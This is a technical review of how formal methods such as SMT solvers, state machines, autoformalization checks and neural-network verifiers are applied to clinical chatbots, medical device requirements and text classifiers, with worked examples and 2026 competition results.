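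Code can still limit what a model does after reading such text. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check a model's tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as look up an order (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*). One rule requires the model to identify the customer before it opens the customer's order. An SMT solver checks each proposed call against the earlier ones, and if the call would break a rule, the program blocks it and has the model try again. In simulated customer service, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. A hospital could use a similar rule to keep a model from opening a patient's record before an identity check. The guarantee holds whatever text led to the call, but it does not cover what the model writes to the user.

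### A catheter-care chatbot built from state machines

Another way to limit a model is to let fixed code run the conversation. *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that works this way, built at a cancer centre in Seoul. It advises patients with a PICC, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm towards the heart and delivers chemotherapy.

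Nurses wrote the hospital's advice as yes-or-no decision trees, and Lee and colleagues turned these into 30 finite-state machines with 130 states and 72 conditional transitions. In one tree, the chatbot asks a patient with a fever for their temperature and, if it is above 38°C, advises them to seek medical attention immediately. A model checker could search machines of this size almost instantly and check, for example, that every path from "above 38°C" ends in that advice. The team instead evaluated the chatbot with nurses.

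Three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the state-machine chatbot with two simpler versions on 43 questions from real patients. One was the same fine-tuned language model (GPT-4o-mini) on its own, and the other added a search of the hospital's educational materials. At least two of the three nurses preferred the state-machine version on 34 questions. They rated it lower than the model alone for efficiency (3.33 against 4.00 out of 5), and one complained of "so many back-and-forths" before the chatbot simply gave a contact number. The nurses did not know which version was which, but the state-machine version's longer, multi-turn replies could have revealed it. Only one question concerned an emergency, and no patients took part. The study suggests that experienced nurses like this style of advice, but does not show whether it is safer.

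The state machines control only the middle of the conversation. The language model first reads the patient's question and returns the name of a machine with a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.8, that machine takes over. Otherwise the model answers with the help of the document search. The model generates the score itself, and nothing in the design ensures that a choice scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. If a patient writes that their arm feels tight after swimming, and the model chooses the machine for exercise advice over the one for arm swelling, the wrong machine will run without any error.

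Keyword matching interprets a patient's simple yes or no, and the model classifies less clear answers. If the model cannot classify an answer, the program closes the state machine and returns to the document search. A patient who answers the temperature question with "I don't have a thermometer but I can't stop shivering" could therefore drop out of the fever protocol when they most need it. The model also rewrites every reply in friendlier language, which could weaken even a correct "seek medical attention immediately" written by the nurses.

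A fixed message avoids this last problem because a developer can check its wording in advance. Safespace, a chatbot that Pinna and colleagues tested with students, stops generating replies when it detects self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and shows an emergency message that the team designed with university counsellors. The detection still depends on a language model, and the study tested it only weakly because the team excluded students who had scored above 0 on item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead.

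## How does a clinical requirement become a formal specification?

Schemas and state machines enforce exact rules, but clinical requirements usually start as English sentences. Somebody has to translate them before a solver or model checker can use them. Engineers used to do this by hand, as Kim and colleagues did for the infusion pump. Researchers now also use language models, a practice known as autoformalization.

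A translation, like a medication record, can be valid and still be wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time.

### One sentence, two formulas

A haemodialysis machine pumps blood out of the body, cleans it and returns it. Air in the returning blood is dangerous, so the machine has a sensor for it. One published requirement sets the limit for detected air at 0.2 mL if the flow through the sensor is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min". The next sets it at 0.3 mL for a flow of 200 to 400. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate the first requirement several times, and the formulas did not all mean the same thing. With *f* for the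 flow and *a* for the limit, two possible readings are

0 ≤ *f* ≤ 200 → *a* = 0.2

0 ≤ *f* < 200 → *a* = 0.2

The two formulas differ only in whether 200 belongs to the range. A solver can find this difference by searching for values that satisfy the second formula and violate the first. It could return a flow of *f* = 200 and an air limit of *a* = 0.3. Suppose 0.25 mL of air passes the sensor at that flow. A machine built to the first formula treats this as too much air, while one with a limit of 0.3 mL lets it pass. Staff may well choose a flow of 200 because it is a round number.

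### Four faults, and which ones a solver can find

The same pair of requirements can illustrate four faults that a specification may have. The last two examples are invented.

| Fault | Example | Can a solver find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Both ranges include 200, so the limit there must be 0.2 mL and also 0.3 mL | Yes, if the search covers that flow |
| Incomplete | Neither range includes 200, so no limit applies there | Only if someone has stated what the rules must cover |
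| Unfaithful | The formula has 2.0 mL where the sentence has 0.2 mL | Not without a correct formula for comparison |
| Faithful to a bad clinical rule | The formula matches the sentence, but 0.2 mL is too much for a small child | Not unless another formal rule conflicts with it |

Even the contradiction is easy to miss. If an engineer checks only whether all the rules can hold together, the solver reports that they can, for example at a flow of 100 mL/min. To find the contradiction, the engineer has to ask about a flow of 200 mL/min, or ask whether two rules can ever apply at once with different results. An undetected contradiction can also invalidate later checks, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The solver would then confirm any proposed answer about what the machine must do at 200 mL/min.

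The engineer can find the gap by adding a requirement that every flow from 0 to 400 has a limit. The solver will then return 200 as a flow without one, but someone has to think of that requirement first. The solver can't detect the other two faults because they concern how the formula relates to the English sentence or to patients, and its input includes neither.

### How VERIMED audits a set of requirements

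Hall and Eiers built VERIMED to look for such faults in 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine. The system uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the SMT solver Z3. Every prompt includes the same list of 85 typed variables, so formulas written separately use the same variable names and the solver can combine them.

VERIMED first checks each requirement for ambiguity. The model translates the requirement into a formula five times, using a setting that makes its output vary. For every pair of translations, the solver searches for a state of the machine that one formula allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, VERIMED flags the requirement and returns the state to the model, which rewrites the English sentence. This repeats until all five translations are equivalent, and a person then reviews the new wording.

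The model next translates the whole set into a single file. If the solver rejects the file because of a syntax error, the model tries again with the error message. Most of the rules have the form *p* → *q*, such as "if the fluid is too cold, sound the alarm". With *C* for background facts, such as that flows are never negative, the solver then runs four searches:

- Consistency: can *C* and all the rules hold together?
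- Vacuousness: can *C* and *p* hold together? If not, the rule never applies.
- Violatability: can *C* and *p* hold while *q* fails? If not, the background facts already guarantee the rule.
- Redundancy: can *C*, *p* and all the *other* rules hold while *q* fails? If not, the other rules already guarantee this one.

The ambiguity check flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and none after they were rewritten. The published counts are hard to interpret because one requirement has 14 distinct encodings from only five samples. The full set was consistent, none of the 39 conditional rules was vacuous, and two rules were redundant.

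One of the two redundant rules stops the blood pump and sounds an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit. The alarm rule is unnecessary if this requirement is assumed to hold. But a tube can still come loose, and an engineer who deleted the alarm rule would remove the response to that event. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a rule, not as proof that the rule is unnecessary.

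A set of requirements can be consistent and still contain errors. Hall and Eiers planted defects by altering one requirement at a time, for example by reversing the response to dialysis fluid colder than 33°C, and all 64 altered sets were still consistent. The solver detected 63 of the 64 changes when it compared each altered formula with the original. Because a team writing a new specification has no correct original to compare with, this result shows that the formulas are sensitive to changes in meaning, but not that VERIMED would find such errors in practice.

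VERIMED also uses the solver to correct answers to questions about the machine. Hall and Eiers wrote 65 questions, such as what the machine must do if the fluid reaches 43°C during start-up. The model got about half of them right at the first attempt. It then had up to five more attempts, with different feedback in each condition:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
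| A message that the answer was rejected | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

A counterexample here is a state of the machine that satisfies the requirements but not the proposed answer. Counterexamples help a great deal, partly because they nearly reveal the correct answer. Each answer is a set of true-or-false fields, and the feedback lists the fields that conflict. "Accuracy" means agreement with the formal model, so if a requirement were mistranslated in the model, an answer that matched the mistranslation would count as correct.

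The formulas describe only the current state of the machine, so a requirement that a pump "stops and remains stopped" loses its reference to time. Hall and Eiers acknowledge this and advise against using the results in safety-critical work without independent expert review.

### Guidelines that conflict in one patient

Clinical guidelines commonly contain contradictions that appear only in certain states, because specialist societies write each guideline for one disease and many patients have several. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) searched for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys.

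One system uses a language model (DeepSeek-V3.1) to turn each recommendation into a condition and an action. For example, one rule recommends a drug for patients with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, and another rules it out for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. A solver checks whether a patient could meet both conditions. Since one could, the system reports a conflict. A plain consistency check would miss this conflict, because both rules hold for any patient with normal blood pressure.

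Xie and Du classify conflicts between rules by how the rules' patient groups overlap. They counted 37 pairs of rules with opposing advice for exactly the same patients, and 115 in which one rule's patients were a subset of the other's. In the other 2,442 pairs, about 94% of the total (the paper's text gives 90.6%), the groups only partly overlapped. That count probably overstates the problem for clinicians, who would usually let a contraindication override a recommendation. One published example pairs a rule to "avoid" metformin when kidney function is low with a rule that it is "contraindicated" when kidney function is lower still, which many doctors would read as consistent advice. The solver also shows only that a patient covered by both rules is logically possible, not that many such patients exist.

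Translation was the weak point. One of the researchers, trained in medicine and data science, checked 565 rules and judged 80.1% exactly right. More than half the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could become a rule for all patients because the sentence itself did not mention diabetes. Xie and Du corrected these errors before counting conflicts.

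Xie and Du also compared the uncorrected system with language models working alone, on 226 pairs of rules. The system found 89.8% of the conflicts with a classifier precision of 82.6%, for an F1 score (a combined measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.861. GPT-5 found 18.6% with a classifier precision of 75%, for an F1 score of 0.298. The comparison favours the system because they built the test set from its own output, which experts then corrected. A conflict that the system never proposed could be missing from the test.

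### Does agreement show that a formula is right?

When researchers have no correct formula to check a translation against, they often compare several translations with one another. The more independent the translations' errors are, the more strongly their agreement suggests that they are right. If each of five translations has an independent 10% chance of making a particular mistake, all five will make it once in 100,000 cases. But if a sentence is worded so that the model misreads it in the same way 95% of the time, all five will agree on the wrong reading in 77% of cases. Samples from a single model share its training, so they tend to contain the same misreadings. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

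A round trip is another way to test agreement. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a model translate a rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and then translate that English into a second formula. A solver compared the two formulas. If the last two translations are accurate, the formulas will agree even if the first translation was wrong. For example, if the first translation drops the exception from "sound the alarm unless the patient is disconnected", the English version and the second formula will lack it too.

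Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repair with the same model throughout raised this to 79% to 86%. A separate, smaller language model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. Across all the repair methods, it classed the two texts as contradictory or unrelated for 16.2% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 28.7% of the rest. Agreement is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, probably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. The 16.2% is rough because the smaller model also makes mistakes, particularly when two texts share many words. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns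 that a round trip does not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct.

The rules that repair did not fix had features common in clinical writing. Some had exceptions, which the back-translation turned into positive statements and the second formula then reversed. Others had nested conditions or a threshold that depended on another quantity.

In VERIMED, all 64 formulas passed a round-trip test of this kind. For a second device, a PCA pump with 144 requirements, 135 passed at once and the other nine passed after one round of repair. But rewriting a requirement can make its translations agree by changing its meaning. One haemodialysis requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". All five translations of the rewritten version agree, but it requires exactly the set rate and omits the option of a set volume.

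Translations can also agree when the requirement contains a vague word. Another original requirement is that the machine bypass the filter if the concentration of the dialysis fluid "is incorrect". The rewritten version still does not define "incorrect", yet all its translations agree, presumably because each uses the same true-or-false variable for it. The solver compares how the formulas use that variable and does not check how someone decides its value.

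### Checking a formula against its English sentence

A more direct check is to compare the formula with the sentence it came from. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this in two steps. One language model translates the formula into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model, the judge, then decides whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. The requirement is hidden from the first model because a model that has just read "sort this list" tends to interpret the formula as describing sorting.

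Sorting also illustrates an incomplete specification. If the formula requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier will prove that program correct. When the formula is translated back, the judge can notice that it doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal artifact. Of these, 362 were textbook programs in the language Dafny, and the rest were competition mathematics problems in three theorem-proving languages. None of the pairs were clinical. The faulty pairs contained planted errors, and all 182 faulty Dafny specifications still passed verification. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had reworded a formula without changing its meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits.

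The main measure averages the share of faithful pairs the tool accepts and the share of faulty pairs it flags. The tool scored between 87.9 and 93.1 percent across the four languages. A single model that read both texts at once scored 79.6 to 84.0 percent, or 83.0 to 88.9 percent when its prompt listed harmless rewordings and typical errors.

For Dafny, the tool flagged 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the faithful ones. In practice, faulty specifications may be much rarer than in the test. If 50 of 1,000 specifications were faulty, these rates would produce about 47 correct flags and 79 false alarms, so about 37% of the flags would be correct. Reviewing only the 126 flagged specifications would still save an engineer time, but it would miss about three of the faulty ones.

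The tool's improvement was mostly on faithful pairs. In the theorem-proving language Lean, the tool flagged 88.4% of the faulty pairs, while the single model with the longer prompt flagged 95.9%. A team that worries more about missed faults than about extra reviews might prefer the single model for Lean. The tool's advantage also depends on the models. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a variant of the tool did about as well as one call with the longer prompt. In two of the languages, most of the planted faults were simple negations, which are easy to catch, so the scores may be lower for the subtle omissions in real requirements.

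### "Appropriate", "empathetic" and "at risk"

All these checks depend on the English sentence having an agreed meaning for the formula to match. Experts may each have a clear but different meaning in mind for a word such as "appropriate". In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was 0.204 for empathy and at most 0.295 overall, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Three raters are few, and the measure also falls when most replies receive similar scores, but interviews with the psychiatrists confirmed that their standards differed.

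The lowest value, 0.087, was for whether a reply set proper boundaries. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. With *r* for the reply, these standards become two formulas:

StatesIsAI(*r*) and StatesNotProfessional(*r*)

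not ClaimsTherapy(*r*) and SuggestsProfessional(*r*)

The reply "That sounds exhausting, and your doctor could help you with it" meets the second standard and fails the first. Rewording could settle the two readings of the air limit, but it can't settle this conflict, because the psychiatrists disagree about what a chatbot should do. Someone with authority has to choose between the standards, since averaging the psychiatrists' scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

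Clinicians can disagree just as widely about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations. In 27.5% of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". Autoformalization would not expose such a dispute, because a model given the requirement about crisis numbers would probably produce Risk(*m*) → HasResource(*r*) every time, and that formula does not show that clinicians disagree about what counts as Risk.

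A partial specification can still be useful. A developer does not need to define empathy to guarantee that a reply contains a crisis number whenever the risk flag is on. Where experts differ, the developer can sometimes require everything they ask for, such as a reply that meets both psychiatrists' boundary standards.

This works well for requirements that are easy to combine, but it can damage qualities that the specification leaves out. The third psychiatrist in the study warned that a "safe" reply can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat. A developer who adds a reminder and a referral to every reply may satisfy both boundary standards and still drive people away. Names in a specification can also mislead. If a check for a crisis number is called "SafeReply" instead of "ContainsCrisisNumber", a hospital manager who reads that every reply has passed could reasonably believe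 that someone has verified much more.

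## How is a neural network that classifies text verified?

The solvers in the previous section worked on written rules. A classifier that flags messages from people at risk has no complete specification of that kind, so researchers prove a narrower property. With *N* for the network, *S* for a region of embeddings and *c* for a class, it reads

for every vector *x* in *S*, *N* assigns class *c* to *x*

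Suppose a developer takes the message "I don't want to be here any more", writes several versions with the same meaning and computes their embeddings. *S* could be the smallest box that contains all these vectors, and *c* the class "risk". A proof would cover all of the infinitely many vectors in the box. It would not show that "risk" is the right class, or that the box contains the embeddings of many other real sentences. It would also not cover the model that computes the embeddings, because it would start from the vectors.

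A network with two classes computes a score for each and assigns the class with the higher score. Let *y* be the score for "risk" minus the score for "no risk". The property holds if *y* is above 0 everywhere in *S*, so the verifier computes a lower bound on *y* over *S*.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Here is a network with two of them and a two-number embedding, where *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

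*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.05

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value at each step. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does *h*₁. The second sum lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. Therefore *y* is at least 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = −0.15 and at most 0.5 − 0 + 0.05 = 0.55. These bounds are sound, but they neither prove nor disprove that *y* is above 0. The lower bound is too low because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. For *y* to reach −0.15, *h*₁ would have to be at its minimum, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, while *h*₂ was at its maximum, which needs *x*₁ = 0.6.

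Linear relaxation preserves some of that connection. For a sum *z* between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so *h*₂ ≤ 0.75*z* + 0.075. The first neuron is always active, so *h*₁ is simply *x*₁ − *x*₂. Substituting both gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.75(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6) − 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.25*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 0.425

The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.3, where it is 0. This is much better than −0.15, but the property requires *y* to be *above* 0, so the proof still fails.

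Some verifiers use zonotopes, shapes whose slanted sides show which values vary together. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a zonotope passes through a weighted sum without losing accuracy. Like linear relaxation, the method therefore loses accuracy only at the ReLUs and other non-linear steps.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into two cases based on *h*₂, the neuron that causes the trouble. If *h*₂ is active, it equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6, so *x*₁ cancels out and *y* = 0.65 − 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.05 and 0.45. If *h*₂ is inactive, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.05, which lies between 0.15 and 0.55. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so *y* is at least 0.05 throughout the region and the property holds. If a case had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again on another neuron.

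An SMT solver searches for an input with *y* ≤ 0, treating each ReLU as either active or inactive. The first neuron can't be inactive because *x*₁ is always larger than *x*₂. If *h*₂ is active, *y* ≤ 0 would require *x*₂ to be at least 0.325, but *x*₂ is at most 0.3. If *h*₂ is inactive, *x*₁ would have to be at most 0.25, but it is at least 0.4. No case has a solution, so no counterexample exists.

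| Method | Result in the example | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | *y* ≥ −0.15 | No |
| Linear relaxation | *y* ≥ 0 | No |
| Branch-and-bound | *y* ≥ 0.05 | Yes, if an exact solver settles the final cases |
| SMT-based search | No input gives *y* ≤ 0 | Yes |

### Why complete methods can be slow

One split gives two cases, ten splits give up to 1,024, and a hundred give up to about 10^30. The actual number is usually far smaller, because a neuron like *h*₁, which is active throughout the region, needs no split, and good bounds can settle a case long before the verifier has split every neuron. But the problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness for that reason.

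*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of test problems that show why verification is difficult. Each problem starts as a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A program turns the puzzle into a network with one hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Half of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network has a counterexample only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

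The fast methods lose precision in deeper networks because their bounds loosen with every layer. According to Casadio and colleagues, interval bounds cannot certify any useful robustness property in networks of more than about ten layers.

### Word substitutions

*S* can be a box around embeddings, but it can also be defined by word substitutions. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) state the usual property for substitutions in *S-GBT*. For each word in a text, a program builds a set of substitutes from the nearest words in the embedding space. The classifier has the property if it assigns the same, correct class to every text made by replacing any number of words with their substitutes.

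A 20-word message with eight substitutes for each word has 9^20 versions, or about 10^19. Interval bound propagation can cover all of them at once. For each position, the verifier finds the smallest box containing the vectors of the original word and its eight substitutes, then passes all 20 boxes through the network. If it shows that "risk" has the higher score everywhere in the boxes, then "risk" has the higher score for every version. The boxes also contain many vectors that belong to no word, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds for all the real versions.

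Because the bounds are loose, researchers usually train the network to make them tighter. Bouri and colleagues penalise the network during training for steep slopes and for sharp curvature. If each input *j* changes by *δ*ⱼ, they show that an output changes by at most

Σ *M*ⱼ|*δ*ⱼ| + ½ Σ *T*ⱼₖ|*δ*ⱼ||*δ*ₖ|

where *M*ⱼ is a limit on the slope and *T*ⱼₖ a limit on the curvature. As they define it, *M*ⱼ limits the slope over the whole input range, so the first sum would be a valid bound by itself and the second only makes it looser. The benefit of their method therefore presumably comes from the smoother network that this training produces.

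They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo text classification dataset. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no covered change alters the class. They used two older kinds of network: recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and convolutional networks, which process short runs of words.

A guarantee of this type depends on the list of substitutes. If "pills" is on the list for "tablets", the proof covers that change, but not a misspelling, an added "not" or a complete rewording. Bouri and colleagues also point out that many certified defences assume, often unrealistically, that the developer knows which substitutes an attacker will use.

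### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be used with much larger models, but its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. The developer builds a new classifier that runs the original on many randomly altered copies of a message and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original. The method needs only the original's outputs, so it works regardless of the original's size and internal structure.

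A simple version hides words at random. For a 100-word message, it might make 1,000 copies, each with 20 randomly chosen words visible and the rest masked. If the original classifier labels 950 of these copies "risk", a standard statistical bound shows that at least 92% of all possible copies would get the same label, with a probability of error below 0.001.

If someone replaces any two words of the message, only copies in which at least one of those words is visible can change, and these make up 36.2% of the possible copies. The share labelled "risk" can therefore fall by at most 36.2 percentage points, from 92% to 55.8%. That is still a majority, so the smoothed classifier returns "risk". With three replaced words the share could fall to 42.8%, so the developer can certify two replacements but not three.

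The probability of error in this guarantee, usually written α, is the chance that random sampling produces an unlucky set of copies that leads to a false certificate. It does not measure how likely the classifier is to be wrong about a patient. In the studies that Casadio and colleagues list, α ranges from 0.001 to 0.05, and most of the studies used between 5,000 and about 30,000 copies. If a developer certifies 10,000 messages, up to 10 certificates could be false on average with α = 0.001, and up to 500 with α = 0.05.

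In the masking version, the certificate covers every possible replacement, including those that reverse the meaning. A long message might contain the sentence "I would never hurt myself". If the smoothed classifier labels the message "no risk" and has a certificate for two words, it is guaranteed to give the same label after someone changes "never" to "probably", and so to miss the risk.

Limiting the replacements to words of similar meaning reduces this problem. *CluCERT* (2025) does this for large language models, taking substitutes from the dictionary WordNet, nearby embeddings and specialist word lists. It uses 1,000 altered copies of each text. Its evaluation used general material such as film reviews, news and school mathematics.

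### What size of model can each method handle?

The survey by Casadio and colleagues shows the progress each family had made by about 2023. Sizes are given as orders of magnitude. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Method | Changes covered | Largest networks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT and branch-and-bound | Boxes around sentence embeddings | Small feed-forward networks | 10^4 |
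| Interval bound propagation | Word substitutions or deletions | Recurrent, convolutional and small attention-based networks | 10^5 |
| Linear relaxation and zonotopes | Small shifts in word vectors | Small transformers | 10^6 |
| Randomised smoothing | Word substitutions | Transformers | 10^8 to 10^9 |

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size. This is because their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer multiplies each value only by a fixed weight.

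*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on these products. If two values *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and also at most *k*. An earlier method always used one of these bounds, in this case *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.2, the product is 0.18, but that method gives a bound of 0.9 instead of 0.2. Taking the smaller bound each time would be more accurate, but the result would no longer be a flat surface, and the number of surfaces to track would grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead write the smaller value with a ReLU, as min(*q*, *k*) = *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*), and then apply existing relaxation methods for ReLUs.

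They tested this on ten transformer classifiers for sentiment, including the compact model TinyBERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. For most of the tasks, their bounds were clearly tighter than those of the earlier method but took longer to compute. All the models were encoders, which classify a text but don't write replies.

So far, researchers have verified only parts of models that generate text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses single attention layers in GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For perturbations of at most 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9% of 480 queries about the second layer, while CROWN, a linear relaxation method, certified 0.2%. These results concern attention inside the model, not the text it generates. Llama-3.3-70B, which Lyu and colleagues used as a fact extractor, has more than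 500 times as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown". It lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, then added up each tool's scores across the 24 benchmarks of the main track.

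One of these benchmarks, safeNLP, tests text classifiers. Casadio and three colleagues built it from questions about whether a chatbot is human and questions about medicine. The networks are tiny, with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and about 4,000 parameters. A larger language model computes the embeddings beforehand and is not itself verified. Each of the 1,080 properties requires the network to assign the positive class to every point in a box around the embeddings of one sentence and its altered versions. Verification tools had 20 seconds to check each property.

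| Tool | Overall score | safeNLP: proofs | safeNLP: counterexamples | safeNLP: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 387 | 660 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 390 | 573 | 86 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 161 | 662 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Its developers produced it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

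The two leading tools determined whether each safeNLP property holds, so the algorithms no longer limit verification for networks of this size. The developers had trained the networks to resist errors inside the boxes, but in 662 of the 1,080 boxes (61%), at least one vector still receives the wrong class. Such a vector may not correspond to any sentence.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries linear relaxation without branching. It found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. For the other 257 boxes, the property is true, but its bounds were too loose to prove it.

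The results for transformers are weaker. One benchmark contains two image classifiers with two or three transformer layers and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 properties, but it proved all 18 properties for a conventional image network with 138 million parameters. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the architecture and the size of the region.

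The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties and took first place on that benchmark, but the competition could not establish whether the proofs were correct. Under its rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless someone finds a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that answered "holds" every time would also have scored 100. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. It may still have a better method for transformers, but its score is not good evidence of that.

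Even the winning verifier received a penalty on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The worked example showed, using exact arithmetic, that *y* is at least 0.05 throughout the region. Suppose a developer runs the same network in ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3. The computer gets 0.2 for *h*₁ and 0.20000000000000007 for *h*₂, because it cannot store most decimal fractions exactly. The resulting *y* is about 5 × 10^−17 below 0.05, so the proved bound *y* ≥ 0.05 fails for this program. If the program instead subtracts 0.6 from *x*₂ before it adds *x*₁, the two neurons have equal values, *y* is 0.05, and the bound holds.

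The error is harmless here because the developer only needs *y* to be above 0. Errors can be much larger in bigger networks that use 32-bit or 16-bit formats, and they matter for inputs close to the boundary between two classes.

Rounding can also affect the verifier. Linear relaxation gave a lower bound of exactly 0 in the example, and a tiny upward error would have turned that into a false proof that *y* is above 0. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

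For the same reason, the competition changed its counterexample check in 2026. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could have offered *x*₂ = 0.3001 as a counterexample to the claim *y* ≥ 0.05, since *y* can be as low as 0.0498 there. That input lies outside the region, so another tool could have proved the property, and the judges would have had to accept both answers.

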